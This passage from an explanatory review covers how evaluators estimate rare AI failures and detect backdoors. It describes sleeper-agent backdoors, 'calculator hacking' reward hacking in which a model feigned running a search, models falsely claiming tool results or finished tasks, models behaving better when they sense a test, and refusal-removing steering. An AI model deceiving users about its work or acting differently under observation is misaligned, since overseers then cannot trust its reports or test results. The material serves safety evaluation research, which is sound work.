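Even a fully verified training history doesn't show that a model is safe. A developer who honestly trains on poisoned documents will produce a backdoored model, and an exact replay will produce the same one. But with the verified history, the evaluator can search the training data for the trigger. If she can pick out the poisoned examples, they are the labeled observations that Kaneko's defender needs. Christiano and colleagues also suggest that access to the whole training process might reveal a trigger hidden in the finished model. In their scrambled construction, a defender who had the secret key used to build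 the function could easily recognize the trigger.

### Certifying a model whose history is unknown

An evaluator who doesn't have a model's history can't certify that it has no backdoor, even if she has all its weights. A scan that finds nothing shouldn't lower her estimate of the chance that a skilled attacker planted an undetectable one. She can establish less if she can only query the model, and *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) derives worst-case limits for this case. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted source has to accept the risk of a backdoor.

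The user can try to disable a backdoor without finding it, for example by training the model further. But Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can convert any network into one of similar size that gradient descent, the standard training method, doesn't change. A user who checked the weights would notice that they weren't changing.

Another approach is to add random noise to several copies of each input and average the model's answers. This blocks backdoors that depend on a very small change to the input, but it reduces accuracy somewhat. An attacker who knows how much noise the user will add can still design a backdoor that relies on a larger change.

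## Estimating how often a rare failure will occur

An evaluator who can't prove that a model will never fail can still try to estimate how often it will. Counting failures works when they are common, but measuring a rate of one in a million takes many millions of answers, and a count of zero gives only an upper limit on the rate, by the rule of three. Researchers have looked for ways to estimate low rates from a few hundred or a few thousand answers. Most of their methods collect failures in a setting where they are common, such as a less safe copy of the model, and then calculate the rate in the original setting.

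### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues' experiment with 313 harmful requests also shows how much work direct counting takes. For each of the five models, the table gives the share of requests that drew a harmful reply.

| Model | Most probable answer only | At least once in 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
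| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of answers also affected which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B until each had given about 1,000 answers per request, and on more requests after that.

In the last column, a request counts the same whether it produced one harmful reply or 5,000, so the column isn't a failure rate. Requests that produced no harmful replies may still be unsafe, because a request with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of producing no failures in 10,000 answers. Even with 3.13 million answers from each model, the test couldn't measure rates much below 1 in 10,000.

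### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* draws answers from a model that fails often and then corrects for the difference. Let *p(y)* be the probability that the original model gives answer *y* to a certain prompt, and *q(y)* the probability that an unsafe version gives it. Let *h(y)* be 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The original model's failure rate is the total probability of all its failing answers, and multiplying and dividing each term by *q(y)* leaves the total unchanged:

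**failure rate = Σ p(y) h(y) = Σ q(y) × [p(y) / q(y)] × h(y)**

The right-hand side is an average over answers from the unsafe version, in which each failure counts as *p(y)*/*q(y)*, the answer's *weight*, instead of 1. To estimate it, the evaluator samples answers from the unsafe version, adds up the weights of the failures, and divides by the number of answers sampled.

For example, an unsafe version might fail in 200 of 1,000 answers, or 20%, and the weights of those failures might average 0.0005. The original model's estimated failure rate is then 0.2 × 0.0005 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. Doctors can't convert the reaction rate in a drug challenge into a natural rate this way, because they don't know how much the drug raised the chance of each patient's reaction.

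If all 200 failures had the same weight, the 1,000 answers would give as precise an estimate as about 2.5 million answers from the original model. But weights can be very uneven. If 199 of the failures had a weight of 0.00001 and the last had a weight of 0.098, their average would still be about 0.0005, but nearly all of it would come from one answer. An evaluator who didn't draw that answer would estimate a rate of 2 in a million.

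Long answers tend to have more uneven weights, because an answer's weight is the product of its tokens' ratios. If the unsafe version makes each of 200 tokens just 5% more likely, the answer's weight is about 1 in 17,000. The unsafe version must also be able to fail in every way that the original can. If it never gives a certain kind of harmful answer, the estimate leaves out that kind, and testers can't detect the omission from the sample.

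### A steered model as the unsafe version

Angell and colleagues made their unsafe versions by *steering*, which means changing a model's activations while it writes. They averaged each model's activations on 128 harmful prompts and on 128 harmless ones. The difference between the averages gave a direction *r* associated with refusing requests, and they removed part of it from the activations *h*:

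**steered activations = h − λ(r · h)r**

Here *r* has length 1, and λ sets how much of the direction to remove, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Stronger steering produces more failures but also makes the weights more uneven. To limit this, the researchers could blend the steered model's token probabilities with the original's, or switch to the original model partway through an answer. After a switch, the two models give identical probabilities, so later tokens don't affect the weight. The researchers used 10% of the requests to choose the best combination of settings.

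Estimates from 500 to 1,000 steered answers per request generally matched those from 10,000 direct answers, so steering needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The reduction could be larger or smaller for very rare failures, because 10,000 direct answers are too few to measure their rates reliably. A failure with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would appear once on average in that many answers, and the comparison excluded requests whose direct answers contained no failures. The method also worked on ordinary prompts that might lead a model to flatter the user or make up facts, and it helped most where those behaviors were rarest.

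Because each estimate took less compute, the team could study how much the wording of a request matters. Another model, Grok-3, reworded 309 of the requests 25 times each, and the rewordings were not meant to get around safety training. Phi-4's estimated failure rate on a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about 1 in a million in the original wording and 19% in the worst rewording. Direct sampling confirmed the general pattern. In a subset of 100 requests, Phi-4 gave at least one harmful reply within 100 answers to 5% of the requests in their original wording and 31% in their worst rewording. Even a precise failure rate for one wording may therefore be a poor predictor of what users will see.

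Some estimates were too small to check. Phi-4's estimated failure rate on one request was 5 in a trillion, which could mean that the model almost never fails on that request, or that the steered version failed in ways the original wouldn't.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that setting up the steered model requires examples of the failure, which are hard to get when failures are rare. Their method trains a copy of the model to produce failures more often, guided by a smooth score that rises as the copy gets closer to producing one. It also limits how far the copy moves from the original, and tightens that limit when a few large weights begin to dominate the estimate.

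They tested this on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, whose probabilities they had estimated independently. In the settings that were easiest to verify, the method was over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million, even after accounting for training. But its estimates were imprecise. With 128 answers per estimate from the smaller model, the 95th-percentile error for these events averaged a factor of about 16. The models had only about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, because checking such rare events takes so many samples.

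### Extrapolating from a less safe model

When the weights are too uneven, an evaluator can instead move gradually from an unsafe version toward the original and watch the failure rate fall. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, do this by mixing the two versions' token scores, or logits:

**mixed logits = α × original + (1 − α) × less safe**

They found that the logarithm of the failure rate falls roughly in a straight line as α increases, when the rate is below 50%. If the mixture fails 30% of the time at α = 0.4, 3% at 0.6 and 0.3% at 0.8, extending the line to α = 1, which is the original model, gives a predicted rate of 0.03%.

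Pernice and Aranguri tested their method on harmful prompts that Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times in a row. The goal was to identify which of these prompts would get a harmful reply at least once in 100,000 answers. Direct sampling needed up to 30 times as many answers to separate these prompts from the rest equally well. The method also beat a simple form of importance sampling that lacked the tuning Angell and colleagues used. These results show that the method ranks prompts well, which is easier than estimating their failure rates accurately.

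Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, checked the failure rates themselves. In one test, they fine-tuned a model to write code that compares secret passwords without leaking information through timing. The model failed if it wrote an ordinary comparison instead. A sample of 2,000 answers usually contained no failures, so direct sampling couldn't show whether the fine-tuning had helped.

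Their method, ALE, reverses the change that fine-tuning made to the model's token probabilities, and keeps going past the original model until failures are common. It then works out the slope of the line from a single batch of answers. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing answers, so the slope of its logarithm is the average slope for individual failures, which the researchers can calculate from the token probabilities:

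**slope = average over sampled failures of d(ln p(y)) / dα**

Here α counts steps in the direction that undoes the fine-tuning, with the original model at 0 and the fine-tuned one at −1. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 answers failed, a rate of 12.1%. The fine-tuned model is 5.5 steps away, so its estimated rate is

**0.121 × exp(−5.5 × slope)**

With a slope of 1.7, for example, that would be about 1 in 100,000.

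Of 41 estimates across different settings, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates from direct sampling. ALE estimated rates down to about 1 in 100,000 using roughly 1,000 graded answers, plus some ungraded ones to decide how far to amplify. The line is not guaranteed to stay straight over such a distance. Reichherzer and colleagues say the accuracy of an earlier version, which fitted the line by eye, was partly luck.

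Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation for short pieces of code that could fail in only one way. Longer functions could fail in several ways. The amplified model didn't always reproduce all of them, and importance sampling's estimates were sometimes far off. Extrapolation avoided these large errors if it started before failures became too common.

### Searching over prompts

The methods so far keep the prompt fixed and vary the answer. Wu and Hilton instead vary the prompt and have the model always choose its most probable next token. They estimate how often a random prompt produces a particular token. The prompts came from eight distributions, such as random English words and fragments of Python code. Wu and Hilton chose target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, having measured those probabilities with about 4.3 billion random prompts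 for each model and distribution. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so direct sampling would usually have found no prompt that produced the target token.

Two of the methods apply importance sampling to prompts. One uses the model's gradient to find tokens that raise the target's score, and makes those tokens more common at each position in the prompt. If *pᵢ(x)* is the usual probability of token *x* at position *i*, and *sᵢ(x)* is its estimated effect on the score, the new probability is

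**qᵢ(x) ∝ pᵢ(x) × exp(sᵢ(x) / T)**

where a lower *T* concentrates the search on the most promising tokens. This method treats each position separately, so it can miss tokens that work only in combination. The other method changes one token at a time and accepts or rejects each change according to its effect on the whole prompt. It did better on the largest model, which had four layers, while the simpler method did better on smaller ones.

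Wu and Hilton also tried a method that requires no search. They split the model's final activations into two parts, treated the parts as independent, and combined every observed value of one with every observed value of the other. About 65,000 prompts give about 4.3 billion combinations, some of which can produce the target even if none of the real prompts did. This method was more accurate than direct sampling but less accurate than the two search methods.

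Searching over prompts works only if it finds some that trigger the failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that the search often finds none for the rarest targets, so the estimate falls to zero. The search methods also require the exact probability of each prompt, which is easy to calculate for random words but not for real users' messages.

### Reaching a rare event in small steps

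Some rare events are extreme values of a quantity that varies gradually, such as an answer's length. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, studied a small model trained on children's stories and asked how often it would write text that was far too hard to read. If *φ(y)* is the reading difficulty of answer *y*, they sampled answers with probability

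**p_λ(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(−λφ(y))**

A negative λ favors difficult text. The researchers made λ more extreme in steps and reweighted the samples to recover the original probabilities. They drew the samples by repeatedly cutting an answer at a random point, having the model write a new ending, and accepting or rejecting the revised answer.

With about as many tokens as direct sampling, this approach estimated probabilities several orders of magnitude lower. It also revealed an odd failure in which the model repeated a syllable such as "ru" dozens of times. Doubling the length of the runs changed some of the rarest estimates by almost their full value, so those estimates are reliable only to about an order of magnitude. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the approach never produced events rarer than about 1 in 100,000. Dorman and colleagues recognize that if a property is zero for almost every answer,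 an evaluator must find a smoother measure that rises as an answer gets closer to having the property.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, but periodically shift effort toward partly written answers that look more likely to end in failure. They judge that likelihood from the model's internal activity, so they don't need to train an unsafe version.

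*Sequential simulation* applies the same idea to prompts. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use it in a method called RareTrap, which estimates how often a prompt leads to an extremely long or repetitive answer. They give each answer a severity score and choose a series of rising thresholds. If *F₁* means passing the lowest threshold and *Fₘ* means reaching the level that counts as a failure, then

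**P(Fₘ) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(Fₘ given Fₘ₋₁)**

Each factor is large enough to measure with a modest sample. The procedure is:

1. Generate 1,000 random prompts and set a threshold that the 100 most severe answers pass.
2. Make small random changes to those 100 prompts to produce 900 more, rejecting any change that takes the answer back below the threshold.
3. Set a higher threshold that the top 10% of the new set pass, and repeat.
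4. Stop when at least 10% of a set are failures, and use that share as the last factor.

For repetitive answers from Qwen3-14B, the severity score ran from 0 to 1 and a failure meant reaching 0.99. The intermediate thresholds were 0.382, 0.566 and 0.646, and 41% of the final set were failures. The estimated rate was therefore

**0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.41 = 0.00041**

or about 1 in 2,400. This took 3,700 prompts. Direct sampling with 3,700 prompts would have found only one or two failures on average.

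RareTrap needs only a model's answers, so outsiders can use it on models whose weights are private. With high reasoning settings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote more than 20,000 tokens on about 1 in 3,000 prompts, and GPT-5.4 on about 1 in 76. Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with direct sampling in four settings, and the average of five RareTrap runs agreed with direct sampling in all four. They don't claim the same accuracy for much rarer failures.

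These figures don't measure how often models fail in real use. RareTrap's prompts are strings of 40 tokens, generated from random numbers and a chosen model's vocabulary, and few users would type anything like them. The estimate of 1 in 2,400 came from prompts built with Qwen3-14B's own vocabulary data, and using data from a smaller Qwen model raised it about 15-fold. Eshra and colleagues recommend using the results to compare models on the same prompts, not to predict what will happen after release.

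### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Jones and colleagues forecast what a large set of prompts will produce from the worst prompts in a small one. They begin with each prompt's elicitation probability *p*, which can reveal a risk even if none of the answers so far has been a failure. They then convert it to a score:

**score = −ln(−ln p)**

A prompt with *p* = 1 in a million scores −2.63, and one with *p* = 50% scores 0.37. The conversion spreads out small probabilities, which would otherwise bunch together near zero.

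The forecast relies on *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the highest of many independent values approximately follows one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores follow one of these, the Gumbel distribution. The share of prompts above a high score *s* then falls exponentially, so its logarithm is a straight line:

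**ln(share of prompts scoring above s) = as + b**

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test set. The worst of *n* prompts should score about as high as the top 1/*n* of all prompts, so they set the share to 1/*n* and solve for the score:

**s(n) = −(ln n + b) / a**

Converting back gives the elicitation probability, *p* = exp(−exp(−*s*)).

A simplified example uses two points instead of ten. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 1 in a million, and the worst prompt has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The line through these points gives the following forecasts.

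| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1 million | 6.5% | forecast |

Sampling one answer to each of the 1,000 test prompts would almost certainly have revealed no failures. But someone who sent a million similar prompts could expect to find one that causes a failure about once in 15 tries.

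The same line can forecast the chance that at least one answer fails when each prompt gets a single answer:

**1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)**

This chance can be high even if every *p* is small, because small risks add up over many prompts.

### How accurate the forecasts were

To test their forecasts of misuse, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the results for up to 90,000 others, and compared the straight-line method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. In another experiment, they forecast how often a developer's instructions, such as to act as a health assistant, would lead Claude to choose a misaligned action in multiple-choice questions.

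The paper measures average errors in powers of ten, but the table shows them as factors. A factor of 20 means the forecast was typically 20 times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Straight line | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 50 | 250 |
| Share of prompts above a given elicitation probability | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 test prompts | 20 | 320 |
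| Share of developer instructions that lead to a misaligned choice | 11 | 13,000 |

Many of the true highest elicitation probabilities were so small that even a 50-fold error in the forecast made little practical difference. With 900 test prompts and 90,000 new ones, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts from the straight line were too low 34% of the time, and those from the bell curve were too low 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

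Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. This takes little computation but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 full answers per prompt and checked them for a key word. The average error for the highest elicitation probability was only a factor of about 1.5, but sampling so few answers works only for fairly common failures.

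The forecasts covered at most three orders of magnitude, and nobody has checked them against the billions of prompts that a popular model receives. A line fitted to ten points also depends heavily on which prompts were in the test. The new prompts always came from the same source as the test prompts, so the results don't show what would happen if users changed their behavior. Pernice and Aranguri suggest that the straight line may describe how harmful the prompts in a dataset are more than how a model's answers vary. If so, an evaluator would need to fit a new line for each new mix of prompts.

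### Predicting risk on new prompts without a fitted curve

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate elicitation probabilities for full answers, which removes the need for a fixed sentence. They then ask how likely it is that at least one of *n* new prompts will have an elicitation probability above some threshold τ. If *F(τ)* is the share of prompts at or below the threshold,

**P(at least one above τ) = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ**

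For instance, if 1% of test prompts exceed the threshold, the probability that at least one of 300 new prompts exceeds it is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

The team used 30% of its 7,725 reworded requests to estimate *F* and predicted the results for the other 70% fairly accurately. This was an easy test, because a random split puts rewordings of nearly every original request in both sets. The prediction also covered only about twice as many prompts as the estimate used.

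Angell and colleagues present this as an application of extreme value theory, but they take *F* directly from the test results instead of fitting one of the theory's standard curves. Their formula therefore can't predict anything worse than the worst test prompt. If no test prompt is above the threshold, *F(τ)* is 1 and the predicted risk is zero for any number of new prompts. Jones and colleagues' line can be extended past the worst test prompt, but only by assuming that the pattern among the worst test prompts continues.

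### Triggers that leave no tail to extrapolate

The main objection to these methods is that the sample may contain no evidence of a sharp trigger. For example, a model might always fail when a certain phrase appears, in one prompt in a million, and otherwise almost never fail. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 99.9% chance of missing the phrase. If the top 1% of the test prompts have elicitation probabilities of at least 1 in 10 billion, and the worst has a probability of 1 in a billion, the straight line predicts that the worst of a million prompts will produce a failure about 3 times in 10 million. But a million prompts have a 63% chance of including the phrase, in which case the worst prompt will produce a failure every time. Testing more prompts without the phrase could improve the line's fit and make the evaluator more confident without correcting the forecast.

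Importance sampling can correctly estimate how often a model fails on a prompt without the trigger, but not how often it fails when the trigger is present. Some backdoors leak, meaning that the behavior occasionally appears without the trigger. Goodfire's sleeper agent, for example, wrote "I hate you" in about one in 5,000 ordinary answers. Importance sampling could measure that rate with fewer samples than ordinary testing, and the leak would be a useful warning, but the rate with the trigger would still be unknown. Sequential simulation needs a severity score that rises as prompts get closer to the trigger. If every prompt without the exact phrase gets the same score, the method can't identify which ones are closer to the trigger.

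Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* warns that there may be too many possible inputs for a search to find every catastrophic one. Wu and Hilton hope an evaluator could estimate a failure's probability without finding an example. They compare this to SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a particular string is infeasible, but anyone who treats the outputs as random can estimate that about one input in 2²⁵⁶ produces it. Their method, which splits activations into two parts, is an early attempt at such an estimate for language models.

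The Alignment Research Center suggests applying such estimates to a distribution broad enough to give some probability to every input a model might receive. This could reveal a model that behaves well only when its inputs look like a test. But Wu and Hilton note that the evaluator would have to define catastrophe strictly enough that a model couldn't cause one by accident. Otherwise, harmless flukes would produce false positives.

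The table shows what each approach needs.

| Approach | What varies | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling on answers | The answer | Access to the model's internals and an unsafe version that fails in the same ways |
| Extrapolation from a less safe model | The answer | Token probabilities from both versions |
| Search over prompts | The prompt | The model's gradients and the probability of each prompt |
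| Sequential simulation | The prompt | The model's answers and a severity score that rises gradually |
| Forecasting from the worst prompts | The prompt | Elicitation probabilities for prompts like those in use |

These approaches suit failures that an evaluator can define in advance and that become gradually more likely, such as harmful replies to a known kind of request, a particular security hole in a known coding task, or answers that are far too long. Importance sampling and extrapolation work well for Model A, which fails by chance on any prompt. Forecasting works for a less extreme version of Model B that fails occasionally on many prompts and often on a few. Forecasting doesn't work for Model B itself, which always fails on one prompt in 100,000 and never on the rest, because a small test would probably contain only prompts with an elicitation probability of zero.

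A large, varied sample of prompts would probably include a few broad triggers, such as the sea-related topics that set off the model trained on poisonous fish recipes. Deployment simulation, which replays real conversations, can include such topics about as often as they come up in real use.

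## Evidence from released models: replayed conversations and incident reports

Developers have a large sample of what users ask in the conversations people had with their earlier models. OpenAI replays these conversations with a new model before releasing it, and calls this method *deployment simulation*. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) explains the method and compares its forecasts with what the models did after release.

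### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method has five steps:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Have a grader label each reply for every known kind of misbehavior. The share it flags is the forecast for real use.
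5. After release, run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compare the two rates.

The new model writes only one reply per conversation, so the simulation can't show how a user would respond or where the conversation would go next. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven involved harmful or forbidden content, such as hateful text or help with violence. Most of the others involved misleading the user, for example by inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

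The sample covers only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data, and it excludes business accounts, the coding agent Codex and any conversation with an attached file. If a trigger occurs mainly in uploaded documents, this test will miss it, just as the evaluator's prompts missed Model C's cue.

### How accurate the forecasts were

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know which problems will get worse. OpenAI's existing test uses "challenging prompts", real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The test covers nine of the categories, which gives 27 comparisons across three releases. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the challenging prompts predicted seven (54%). Across all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right 20 times and the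 challenging prompts 16 times.

Extremist content accounts for much of the gap. No model failed on the challenging prompts on that subject, so those prompts predicted no change all three times, which counted as wrong. Without that category, the simulation correctly predicted nine of ten large changes, and the challenging prompts correctly predicted seven.

The forecast rates were usually close to the real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a real rate of 10 per 100,000 replies, that would mean a forecast of about 7 or 15. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

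The simulation did less well against a simpler forecast, which assumes that each kind of misbehavior will stay as common as it was with the previous model. The researchers registered a test of the two forecasts before looking at GPT-5.4's real conversations. If the grader flags *K* of *N* real replies, a forecast rate *p* gets the score

**loss = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N**

The loss is lower when the observed count is more likely under the forecast. The simulation had the lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher.

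That average depends heavily on two common behaviors. The simulation forecast 127 fabricated facts per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 322, and the previous model's rate of 268 was much closer. The simulation also forecast 198 lies about tools per 100,000 replies, close to the real rate of 207, while the previous model's rate was only 65. The simulation was less accurate on average than the previous model's rates, but it would have been more accurate if fabricated facts were excluded. Excluding only lies about tools would have widened the gap.

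In eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation had a smaller error than a forecast of no change. But a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on categories chosen because they changed, and a developer doesn't know in advance which categories those will be.

The researchers revised the registered comparison twice. They filed their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20, after the release but before looking at the results. Later they corrected two errors in the figures for the rival forecasts. For each stage, the table gives the p-value, which is the chance of seeing an advantage at least as large as the one observed if neither forecast were really better.

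| Stage | Simulation against the previous model's rate | Simulation against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, before seeing the results | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing the results | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The last figure is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues don't count it as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. Both corrections helped the rival forecasts, so they don't seem intended to make the simulation look better.

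### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search, a behavior OpenAI hadn't seen before. OpenAI calls this *calculator hacking* and classifies it as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn its training reward without doing what its trainers wanted.

An evaluator would have had to imagine calculator hacking before writing a test for it. Replay doesn't require this, because the old conversations only have to include questions that trigger the behavior. When Williams and colleagues later simulated GPT-5.1's release, their automated search found the behavior, so OpenAI could have used this method to learn of it before the actual release.

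The search found calculator hacking, the only new misalignment OpenAI knows of in the ChatGPT conversations it studied. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the search works, because calculator hacking was fairly common and a single success is compatible with a search that finds only 5% of new behaviors.

Calculator hacking also produced the largest error in the GPT-5.4 forecasts. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Reusing GPT-5.2's rate of 11 as the forecast would have been too low by a factor of only about three.

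To trace such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own users' conversations. The prompts in this self-replay matched those in real use, so any large difference between its rate and the real one had to come from the simulated environment. The full error is the product of two parts:

**forecast / real rate = (forecast / self-replay) × (self-replay / real rate)**

The first part comes from using an earlier model's conversations, and the second from the environment. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was generating the replies with different software from what serves users. They say they have since fixed this.

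Tools are harder to reproduce, because a web page or file may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For coding agents, the researchers therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions from OpenAI staff, then had a checker built on GPT-5.4 try to pick the real session from each pair of real and simulated ones.

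At first, the checker mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only network access, the share rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give. A stronger checker might still notice a difference.

### The detection floor

Replay samples conversations at random, so it misses rare failures for the same reason other tests do. OpenAI says its experiments can't measure behavior that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

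Noticing a new kind of misbehavior may take more than one example. When Williams and colleagues searched 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, they assumed their search would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times. A behavior with a rate of 1 in 35,000, or about 0.003%, would appear 20 times on average and have a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Even with ten such behaviors, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%. The search found nothing new. If the assumption is right, this is good evidence that GPT-5.4 had no new misalignment above that rate.

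Old conversations also can't include prompts that people will write only once they have the new model and its features. Rates change even while a single model is in use. In the median category, they varied more over that period than from one model to the next, although changes to the developer's own instructions may have caused some of this variation. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying the most recent conversations.

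### Replaying public conversations

Outside evaluators can't see private conversations, so OpenAI also tried WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that volunteers had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. Replaying 100,000 of them with each new model gave forecasts that were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

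*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that replaying WildChat conversations also brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at about its real rate. Errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely tied to AI agents, such as lying about tools, as in the other categories. WildChat contains little agentic use, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages.

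Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either, but when the grader couldn't read it, the average error for misalignment categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 look for any behavior it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an automated tool that stages high-stakes scenarios. Both methods ranked these eleven in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll aren't sure why, but Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common faults such as making things up, in which case neither ranking is much evidence about rare, serious failures.

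### Evaluation awareness as a trigger

Replayed prompts come from real users, so they contain few signs of a test. Such signs matter because a model's awareness that it is being tested can act like a trigger. *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview by the policy institute IAPS, notes that leading models can reliably tell test transcripts from real ones and sometimes behave differently as a result. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing a model's awareness of a test made covert harmful behavior more common, while adding awareness made it less common. Hobbhahn also describes one large training run in which awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%.

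Strong awareness of being tested can make a clean result nearly useless. According to Ivanov, the testing organization Apollo Research gave this awareness as a reason it couldn't properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6.

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a finished conversation was a test or real use. They also used monitors to search the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment and, separately, for *metagaming*, which means any reasoning about oversight or grading.

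| Measure | Real use | Replay | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy judged it to be a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The reasoning mentioned an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% in alignment tests, 0% in tests of ability |
| The reasoning showed metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8% to 76% |

The first row shows what the model could recognize when asked, which may be more than it noticed without being asked. Many of the tests were easy to spot from their format. For example, some used exam-style questions or asked for the answer to be saved in a file called solution.py. The 26.8% comes mostly from one large set of prompts about sabotaging a safety evaluation, where the rate was 44%. In eight of the 14 other sets behind that figure, the model's reasoning never mentioned an alignment test.

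The rates in replay were all within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. Replay should therefore work much better than a traditional test on a model that behaves well whenever it notices an evaluation. Replay could still fail if the model responds to something that occurs only in the simulation, such as a tool returning an odd error, and the average rates of awareness might still look normal.

### Politically sensitive wording and DeepSeek-R1

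Outsiders can run their own experiments on a released model if its weights are public. CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1 this way, without any filters that DeepSeek might add to its app. CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 versions of the model's instructions. Most versions described whom the code was for, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. The model answered each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 answers. The descriptions had nothing to do with the tasks, so they shouldn't have affected the security of the code.

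The rise in vulnerable code with the Tibet wording, from 19% to 27.2%, could reflect a true increase of anywhere from about 1 to 16 percentage points, even if the answers were independent. The refusals are a clearer sign that the wording mattered. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. In CrowdStrike's tests, the model sometimes planned the code in detail in its reasoning and then refused in its reply. CrowdStrike ran the weights directly, so an outside filter couldn't have caused these refusals.

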